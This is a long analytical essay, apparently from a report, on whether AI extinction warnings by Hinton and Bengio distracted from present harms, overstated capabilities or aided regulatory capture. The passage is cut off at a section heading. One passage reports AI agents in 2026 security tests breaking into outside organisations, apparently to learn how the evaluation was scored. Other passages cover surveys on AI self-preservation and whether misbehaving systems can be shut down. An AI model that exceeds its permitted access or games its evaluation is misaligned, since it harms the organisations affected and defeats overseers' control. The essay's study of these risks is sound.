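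Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 rated them more favorably but still placed them fourth of six.

Advocates at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper to advise people campaigning for AI regulation. They believe that AI could cause extinction and want laws to prevent it, so they had no obvious wish to find that the public cares little about the subject. But earlier polling by Seismic had already pointed them towards jobs and relationships, and the new survey supports the strategy they were recommending. The survey also tested only three messages per theme, so one badly written message can lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, which scored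 low largely because of a single message about an AI therapist.

The survey doesn't test the distraction hypothesis directly, because it didn't measure whether a message about extinction made participants care less about jobs. It does suggest that extinction competes only weakly for the public's concern. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. They concede that search figures are volatile and easily affected by news.

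Extinction warnings could still distract institutions even though they have a weak hold on the public. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters give a subject low priority, as they do AI, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. A few hundred officials, legislators and foundation staff could be preoccupied with extinction while the public worries about work.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

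Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the institutional version of the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews, including the *Nature* editorial and remarks by Gebru. In their reconstruction, the argument starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It leads technology executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
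- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute both. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

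They accept that investment rose, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They also accept that executives are prominent, but note that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the Statement on AI Risk. Tobacco and energy executives dominated discussion of their own products, usually by playing down the risks, so wealth and power seem to explain executives' influence better than any particular subject does.

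*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) supports part of each side's case. Leach examined six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Over 15 hours, 21 people testified, and they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The critics were therefore right that industry dominated the hearings. But two of the six hearings were about present harms, namely those to journalism and from election deepfakes, so industry's dominance did not depend on senators discussing extinction. Leach traces that dominance to older habits, such as treating technical progress as good for everyone and industry as the natural source of expertise.

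Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's response in February 2024, when its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. They also argue that frightening people about the future would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may demand more of it now. These points are reasonable, but one incident is weak evidence of what companies say to legislators when they aren't responding to a scandal.

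They cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. These examples show that politicians did not regulate only future risks. But the warnings may still have drawn attention away from present harms, because legislators and their staff can spend months on a bill that a governor then vetoes, time they might otherwise have spent on those harms.

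They argue that the premise linking these effects to distraction fails because attention is not always zero-sum. Like Brauner and Chan, they think one measure can serve both purposes, and they add that discussing extinction can lead people to consider how it might happen, including through ordinary misuse. They admit that there are some trade-offs. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to remove prejudiced text from training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI might consider that a waste of effort.

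The reconstruction makes the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be. It joins four effects into one premise, which is false if any of the four is missing, but a critic needs only one of them. If talk of extinction changed what legislators worked on but did not affect investment or executives' influence, the critics would still be right about legislation. Swoboda and colleagues do not claim that any particular scholar holds the whole argument, and Whittaker, for one, made a simpler complaint about where attention goes.

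Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper states his affiliation on its first page. The institute would benefit if the distraction argument failed, and most of the paper's examples count against that argument. They are therefore more useful as counterexamples to sweeping claims than as a survey of what institutions did.

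### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on indicators from late 2023, collected by a writer who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to the ethics scholars. Besides the executive order, the indicators include bills in Congress, Google searches, ethics scholars' Twitter follower counts, and grants.

Legislative activity, public attention and funding related to AI's present harms did not fall sharply after the warnings. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights between June and November 2023. Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster around the time extinction was in the news. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute.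 On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

The search figures are less uniform. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Bender and falls of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a single newspaper article can prompt both. Copyright is also a poor measure because people search for it for reasons unrelated to AI.

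The grants came only months after the warnings. Foundations often take months to decide on an application, so staff may have chosen some recipients before Hinton resigned. A change in funders' priorities would have shown up in later grants.

The effect of the warnings is hard to isolate, mainly because interest in everything to do with AI grew after ChatGPT. A hypothetical newspaper might publish 100 articles about AI in 2022, 40 of them on present harms, and 400 in 2023, 100 of them on present harms. Its coverage of those harms would have more than doubled, but their share of its AI coverage would have fallen from 40 to 25 per cent. Bengio's supporters could cite the count and the ethics scholars the share, but neither group could tell from these figures how many articles on present harms the paper would have run if Hinton and Bengio had said nothing.

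### The agenda at Bletchley Park

The British government's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 is the clearest example of extinction taking attention that might have gone to present harms. According to the government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the meeting would focus on misuse of the most advanced AI systems, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over them. The government denied that it was minimising misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought that national procedures and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, could deal with them better.

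The UK government's programme included some discussion of present harms. One of its four opening discussions about risk covered election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. The other three were on misuse, sudden leaps in capability, and loss of control.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, the Trades Union Congress and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, published extracts for Connected by Data, one of the groups that organised the letter. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks, and complained that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules. They wanted it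 to address people losing their jobs because of an algorithm, and lenders profiling people unfairly because of their identity or postcode. They said that solving such problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

Warnings like Hinton's and Bengio's probably did shape this agenda. Both men had spent much of the year describing loss of control, and a government would be unlikely to have made it one of two priorities without having heard of the idea. The other priority, misuse, is weaker evidence of their influence, since any government might worry about biological and cyber attacks without thinking about extinction. CSIS, a Washington research institute, judged in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the event had brought long-term risks to the forefront, though it also considered the summit a substantive contribution to international policy.

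The signatories objected to the exclusion of unions and affected communities as much as to the summit's subject, but fear of extinction does not explain that exclusion. The government had limited the meeting to about 100 people and wanted the companies that built the most advanced systems to attend. It might have made similar choices for a summit on AI and employment.

Whether present harms were neglected depends on what the other bodies did about them. If those bodies were making progress, the government had only divided up the work. Swoboda and colleagues defend the division by comparing it with climate summits, which naturally concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison is imperfect because companies sell the same AI models in many countries, so a biased model can do damage in all of them.

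Discussion at the summit went beyond the official priorities. According to the UK government's summary, participants in the session on society described the risks of existing systems as an existential threat to democracy. Hinton's critics had broadened the word "existential" in a similar way earlier that year. The chair's statement, which the government also published, still listed misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives for the summit, told members of the UK Parliament that he considered bias, discrimination and misinformation part of safety too.

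The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had asked for a definition of safety that covered the full range of AI harms. But it thought that addressing them all "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing systems before release and holding their makers accountable would help with many of the harms. It therefore agreed with the letter about the agenda, and with Bengio that the same policy could serve both sets of concerns.

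### The British institute's change of remit

Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. Computer Weekly reported that he had promised it would examine every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. In the institute's founding document, the UK government quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

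In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government wanted it to study the most serious risks instead, and set up a team on the criminal misuse of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned, while Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise.

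The timing and the new remit both suggest that something other than the extinction warnings led the institute to drop bias, even though the change appears to fit the distraction hypothesis. The institute was created during the alarm over extinction, and bias was one of the harms that the ethics scholars cared about most. But its remit included bias in 2023, when the warnings were most prominent, and lost it 15 months later. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, published by the UK government (2025), Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what the institute would work on. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, and extinction was not on the list. The government had replaced some present harms with others that suited a security agency.

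He also presented the change as a way to help the economy grow. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American group that shares many of the ethics scholars' concerns, saw it as a turn towards defence and national security, citing the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Neither explanation relies on Hinton or Bengio.

The warnings may still have had an indirect influence. They helped create an institute to study extreme dangers, and ministers could then drop bias from its work by saying it was less serious than the rest. But a government that wanted to avoid arguments about bias and free speech could have found another reason to drop it, and a minister who mainly feared extinction would have had no reason to add fraud.

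### How to test institutions

What the examples from Congress, California and Britain lack is an estimate of what the same institutions would have done without the warnings. Researchers could get closer to one by taking a large sample of news articles, grants, hearings and bills from before and after May 2023. People who did not know the purpose of the study would record whether each concerned present harms, extinction, both or neither. The researchers would then compare institutions that had heard a great deal about extinction with similar ones that had not:

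Effect = (change among exposed institutions) − (change among the others)

Suppose that legislative committees that heard witnesses on extinction went from four hearings a year on present harms to seven, while other committees went from four to nine. The estimated effect of hearing those witnesses is 3 − 5, or two fewer hearings a year. A simple count would show only that both groups held more hearings on present harms. A committee that invites Hinton may already differ from one that doesn't, so the researchers would need to check that the two groups followed similar trends before the invitation.

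An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could randomly assign state legislators in the United States to receive a briefing on extinction, on present harms or on a subject unrelated to AI, and count the bills they sponsored over the next two years. If 20 per cent of legislators would normally sponsor a bill on present harms, and the extinction briefing reduced this to 15 per cent, researchers would need about 900 legislators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are more than 7,000 state legislators, so this is possible, although any effect would be harder to detect if colleagues compared their briefings.

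Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as distraction, because a fall in the number of bills on present harms would be much more serious than a fall in their share of all AI bills. Even a perfect experiment would come too late to measure the warnings' initial effect, because most legislators have already heard them. Only records from 2023 can show that effect.

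## Whether the warnings exaggerated what AI can do

AI systems improved faster between 2023 and 2026 than some sceptics expected, which makes it harder to argue that Hinton's and Bengio's extinction warnings exaggerated the pace of progress. But higher test scores do not show whether such systems would escape human control and kill everyone.

### Criti-hype and *The AI Con*

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay. He meant criticism that takes inflated claims about a technology at face value and presents them as dangers. Such critics spread the hype and also depend on it, since they would have little to warn about without it.

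*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who objected to emotion recognition software because it could help governments pick out dissidents with great accuracy. In doing so, he accepted the sellers' main claim, that the software works. His objection also did not help job applicants whom employers judge with the same software.

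Vinsel has often criticised academics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he faulted progressive scholars for studying fashionable new technologies instead of the ones already hurting people. LeCun praised the word "criti-hype" on X on 15 February 2023, more than two months before Hinton left Google (LeCun, 2023). Vinsel later appeared on a Vice podcast that applied the word to fears of AI catastrophe.

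In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make the fullest case that extinction warnings are hype. The book opens with a US Senate forum of late 2023 that Bengio attended. Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone there for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines will kill us all, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna consider such figures "based in fantasy". They think talk of doom makes the people who build AI look powerful, even godlike, and lets politicians imagine themselves as heroes.

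Bender told an interviewer that pessimists and enthusiasts both think AI is imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill people or solve their problems (KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*). She also objected to "citations to the future", her phrase for excusing a product's faults by describing what later versions will do. She pointed out that nobody judges a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon by a future model that will get 50.

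Hinton and Bengio cannot easily answer that objection, because they are warning about systems that do not exist yet. The spread of answers at Schumer's forum is weaker evidence against them, because it shows that the people in the room did not know the probability, not that it is close to zero. In his FAQ, Bengio distinguishes unlikely events from uncertain ones and argues that people should respond to uncertainty by investigating it.

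Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the Statement on AI Risk "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the statement a form of bluffing and summed up the signatories' message as "hold me back!", though he thought most of them meant well.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell whom Google fired in 2021), objected in particular to the claim that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity. In an April 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said that Hinton and others "go further" than other people worried about AI when they make this claim.

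LeCun's objection is technical. He told *Wired* in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, was not near. He expected machines to become smarter than people eventually, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*. But he does not think language models will do so. If he is right, the technology that frightened Hinton and Bengio will not lead to dangerous AI.

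How much of this counts as hype depends partly on the definition. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By that standard, a forecast can be hype and still come true. A charge of exaggeration also requires showing that the claim overstates the facts.

### Whether fear brought in money

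When a famous scientist who helped invent AI says it might overpower humanity, investors and managers supposedly discount the extinction warning but remember that he thinks the technology is extremely powerful. Hanna told KQED that AI hype works through the fear of missing out, so a manager who expects competitors to buy such a powerful tool will want to buy it first.

Some evidence fits this account. In 2024 Ng claimed that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their products to interest investors, but he named none. In June 2023 VentureBeat described Sam Altman, on a world tour, as playing both to people who feared runaway AI and to people who wanted few restrictions on current products. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Fear of AI may therefore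 have helped OpenAI attract its first staff and donors, years before Hinton said anything similar.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that ChatGPT explains the later investment more simply. Bengio's FAQ attributed the billions of dollars then flowing into AI to the success of ChatGPT, which already had more than 100 million users. Investors had also put money into deep learning long before the warnings. When Hinton and his students auctioned their company in 2012, it had no product and only a name on its website, according to Bender and Hanna. Four companies bid because of one paper showing that the method worked.

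The executives who gained most from the AI boom rarely spread fear about AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, rose in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in November 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Altman became more reassuring as OpenAI grew, and by late 2023 he was saying he did not think people would go extinct.

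Huang could still have profited from Hinton's warnings without repeating them. Researchers could measure the effect by showing professional investors the same description of an AI start-up, adding Hinton's warning for half of them, and comparing how much each group offered. Without evidence of this kind, the claim that the warnings raised investment remains plausible but unproven. The clearest case of fear attracting money is LawZero, Bengio's own laboratory, whose donors were paying for protection from the products that companies sell.

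### What the two men said about the systems of 2023

Hinton and Bengio made claims about what existing AI systems do, how fast they will improve, and what they will do to people once they have improved. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

Bengio agreed in his FAQ that the AI systems of 2023 were "missing fundamental pieces", chiefly the ability to reason deliberately. He described existing specialised systems as safe, though not always fair or accurate. He wrote that Chaos-GPT, a program someone had instructed as a joke to destroy humanity, was not yet capable enough to do much harm. In response to an imagined objection that the warnings were hype serving a clique of experts and a few companies, he wrote that superhuman AI might still be decades away and that he hoped it was.

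The pause letter Bengio signed was less careful and less accurate than his own account of the technology. Its signatories asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* objected that they had supplied no evidence of this danger. Bender called the letter "just dripping with AI hype", according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, and pointed out that nobody had built a "digital mind". Bengio is responsible for what he signed, so the critics' complaint about the letter is fair.

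The letter appeared on the day Microsoft researchers submitted a paper on GPT-4 that some readers took to mean that AGI had arrived. A writer for The Conversation replied that this was "certainly not true" by any definition of AGI he knew, and suggested that scientists are as prone to groupthink as anyone else.

Hinton made stronger claims about the models than Bengio did. His estimate that GPT-4 held a thousand times as much knowledge as one person is only a rough guess. His belief that a model which explains jokes understands them is harder to judge, because people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands.

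In *"The AI Con" Con*, a blogger answers Bender's argument that language models are only "stochastic parrots" by pointing out that much human learning also consists of associations between neurons. The blogger adds that Bender and Hanna overlook what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. The model therefore no longer learns only to imitate text. Neither argument settles whether models understand anything, but the second is a good reason not to infer a model's limits from its initial training to predict words.

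A person can reject Hinton's view of what the models understand without rejecting his warning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, thought the systems were overrated but was still worried about them. Although he does not get on with Hinton, he sent him his appreciation when Hinton spoke out in May 2023. Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they still differed on technical details but agreed that the risk was serious in both the short and the long term.

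### Forecasts and results

Hinton made his worst forecast, about radiologists, seven years before his warnings. It is a fair example of the exaggeration his critics complain of, because he named a job and a date and overestimated how quickly a technique that worked in research would replace experts in practice. But his forecasts have not always been too early. In 2015 he expected AI no sooner than 2070, and he later decided that date was much too late.

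In March 2023 Hinton thought general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less, which means by 2043. Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years runs from 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge either forecast. In August 2023 Bengio was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive within his range, but in the FAQ he gave 95 per cent for superhuman AI, a harder target, over the same range. The range is therefore better read as an informed guess than as a calculated result.

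People can check whether AI has been improving fast enough to make those dates reasonable. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. That is nearly six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months.

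METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. In March it had also corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, a small change compared with a sixtyfold increase. The more important limit is that a model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a worker.

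Two other tests show even faster gains. People can solve all the interactive puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, but the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the foundation's standard software, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026). It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, so a score can depend heavily on the surrounding software. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

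The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The research group Epoch AI corrected the collection between those dates, after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the corrections could not account for most of the rise.

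These results count against people who expected language models to stall. In late 2023 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan commented on a paper suggesting that models could do little beyond what their training data contained. He said that if this fully explained their surprising new abilities, "the gravy train will run out soon", according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. His prediction was conditional, and developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning. He may therefore have been right about the limits of imitating text, and progress could still have continued by another route.

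Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cannot exceed 100 per cent, so shrinking yearly gains do not necessarily show that AI progress is slowing. El Louadi (2025), a later sceptic, pointed out in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the yearly gain had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But a model that rises from 50 to 66 one year cannot keep gaining 16 points a year for long, however good it becomes, and newer tests with more room for improvement did not show the same decline.

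Nothing has yet disproved LeCun's forecast, partly because it has no date. In September 2026, he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. High scores in mathematics do not refute him, since he never denied that machines could become very good at particular tasks. It is also unclear what would refute him. If a system reached human level after starting as a language model and learning most of its skills through reinforcement learning, he could say that it was no longer a language model.

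| Forecast | Made in | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI no sooner than 2070 | 2015 | Abandoned by Hinton in 2023 |
| Hinton: AI much better than doctors at reading medical images by 2021 | 2016 | Wrong |
| Hinton: general-purpose AI in perhaps 20 years or less | 2023 | Open until 2043 |
| Bengio: human-level or superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years | 2023 | Open until 2043 |
| Narayanan: gains will soon run out if models only draw on their training text | 2023 | Gains continued, with other kinds of training |
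| LeCun: language models will not lead to human-level intelligence | 2023 and later | Open, with no date |

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a more specific warning about how fast AI could advance, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI would speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta. LeCun took no part, as HotNews.ro noted in *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*.

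Their reasoning starts from the fact that only a few thousand researchers develop the most advanced models. If AI systems could do the same job, companies could run many copies at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those systems would help build better successors, which would in turn be better researchers.

Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. They also cite OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were describing their own products, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors think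 that within two years AI could largely automate even research projects that last months, and that losing control of such systems could in the most extreme case lead to human extinction.

The paper acknowledges that shortages of computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. It nevertheless says preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome these obstacles.

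Work that resists automation limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does 26 per cent of a laboratory's work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The laboratory then needs 74 per cent of the time it needed before, so it works 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It would have to automate half of its work to double its speed, and 90 per cent to become ten times faster. Given Anthropic's own figure of 26 per cent, one would therefore expect its finding that its research speed has not undergone a sustained doubling. That finding is evidence against the idea that an explosion has begun, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the automated share kept rising.

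The writer Ramez Naam reached a sceptical conclusion from other data in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He compared trends in several measures and judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. If he is right, models have been improving faster at set problems with clear answers than at the work an intelligence explosion would require.

Toby Ord had questioned the mathematics a month before the paper appeared. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that much depends on the "generation time", the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop. If one generation of AI takes 12 months to build the next, which takes 6 months to build its successor, then 3, and so on, the total never exceeds 24 months, so in theory progress becomes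 infinite by then. That cannot happen if every generation needs at least 3 months to run experiments and train the next model.

Ord's result is less reassuring than it may sound, because he also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and a government would find that hardly easier to manage. If each generation took 3 months, and four successive generations multiplied abilities on some measure by 2, 4, 8 and 16, those abilities would be 1,024 times as great after a year.

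Senior people at leading companies are again telling the world how powerful their products may become, which fits the pattern Bender and Hanna describe. But the signatories acted in a personal capacity, and they want governments to place auditors inside the companies, require reports on how far research is automated, and be able to slow or stop dangerous work. Someone promoting a product would be unlikely to make these demands.

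Hinton and Bengio are not unusual among researchers in taking the idea seriously. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology because it will be able to automate AI research. Krueger is the former student whose worries Bengio once ignored, so he already had a view on the subject.

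El Louadi's strict standard for an intelligence explosion, set in November 2025, was sustained, open-ended improvement without human direction. Nobody has yet observed that, and people still direct the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. His further claim that the record gave the idea no support has become harder to defend, because AI systems now do a measurable share of the work of building their successors.

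### From capability to extinction

Progress in AI removes one reason for dismissing the warnings, namely that machines will not become capable enough to be dangerous for a very long time. It leaves the rest of the argument where it was. For extinction through loss of control, the probability is roughly

P(capable enough) × P(people lose control, if so) × P(everyone dies, if they do).

Someone who puts these at 30, 10 and 10 per cent gets 0.3 per cent. If she raises the first figure to 90 per cent because of the 2026 results, her estimate triples to 0.9 per cent. Someone who starts with 30, 50 and 50 per cent and makes the same change goes from 7.5 to 22.5 per cent. They disagree about control, and mathematics scores provide little evidence about that.

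Events in 2026 provided somewhat more evidence of what AI can do. In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. That month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). METR, which investigated the OpenAI case, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

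That finding partly supports Hinton's argument about the intermediate goals of capable systems, since these agents attacked a real company during a test. In 2023 Bender thought that developers could control language models by restricting their data and adding safeguards before release. The companies involved had full access to their own models and still failed to control them.

But the agents showed no sign of wanting to dominate anyone, and breaking into a company is far from killing everyone on Earth. People also found out and intervened. LeCun can reply that he never trusted language models to be controllable and wants a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. Developers would build limits on its behaviour into the objectives it pursues, so it could not set them aside. Nobody has built such a system at human level, so his confidence that it would be safe has as little direct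 evidence behind it as Hinton's fear that other designs will be lethal.

Specialists also disagree about control. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience of machine learning to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and the average rating in three groups.

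| Statement | Agreed | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
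| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups gave similar answers on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which LeCun says they won't, but differed much more on whether people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. Bengio doubts this in his FAQ because software is easy to copy, a system might gain power too quickly or quietly for anyone to notice, and people who depend on it might resist shutting it down. Only about a quarter of respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, so LeCun's doubts about language models were common among specialists, at least before the results of 2026.

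More than three-quarters of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent considered those risks overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth thought the risks were overstated but still warranted researchers' concern.

Field's sample was far from representative. He emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that he also belonged to. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The responses help show where a worried specialist differs from an unworried one, but they can't be used to estimate how many specialists are worried.

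Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research, and he suggests that better explanations might change their minds. But the concern could come first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Unfamiliarity also cannot explain why the three laureates disagree, because LeCun has argued with Hinton and Bengio about those dangers for years.

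## Whether the warnings helped leading companies shape the rules

LeCun and Ng accused large companies of wanting particular rules. Since 2023, those companies have had to tell legislators in writing which rules they want. The companies' letters, and the laws that passed or failed, are more direct evidence about the accusation than what the two sides wrote about each other's motives.

### What would count as capture

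*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, unsuccessful lobbying for a bad rule is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that legislators wrote without industry's influence.

LeCun's charge holds only if leading companies sought a rule that burdens their rivals more than themselves, and Hinton's and Bengio's warnings helped it pass. Many of the ethics scholars instead allege that companies use talk of safety to obtain weak or voluntary rules. Showing this requires evidence that companies resisted a binding rule, got a milder one, and were helped by the warnings in doing so. A company's opposition to a strict bill supports the scholars' claim and counts against LeCun's.

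People can also easily see capture where there is none. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having captured anyone, because legislators may have wanted the same rule for their own reasons. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture that suit the accuser's business, including Andreessen's and LeCun's.

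### The licence that Congress never passed

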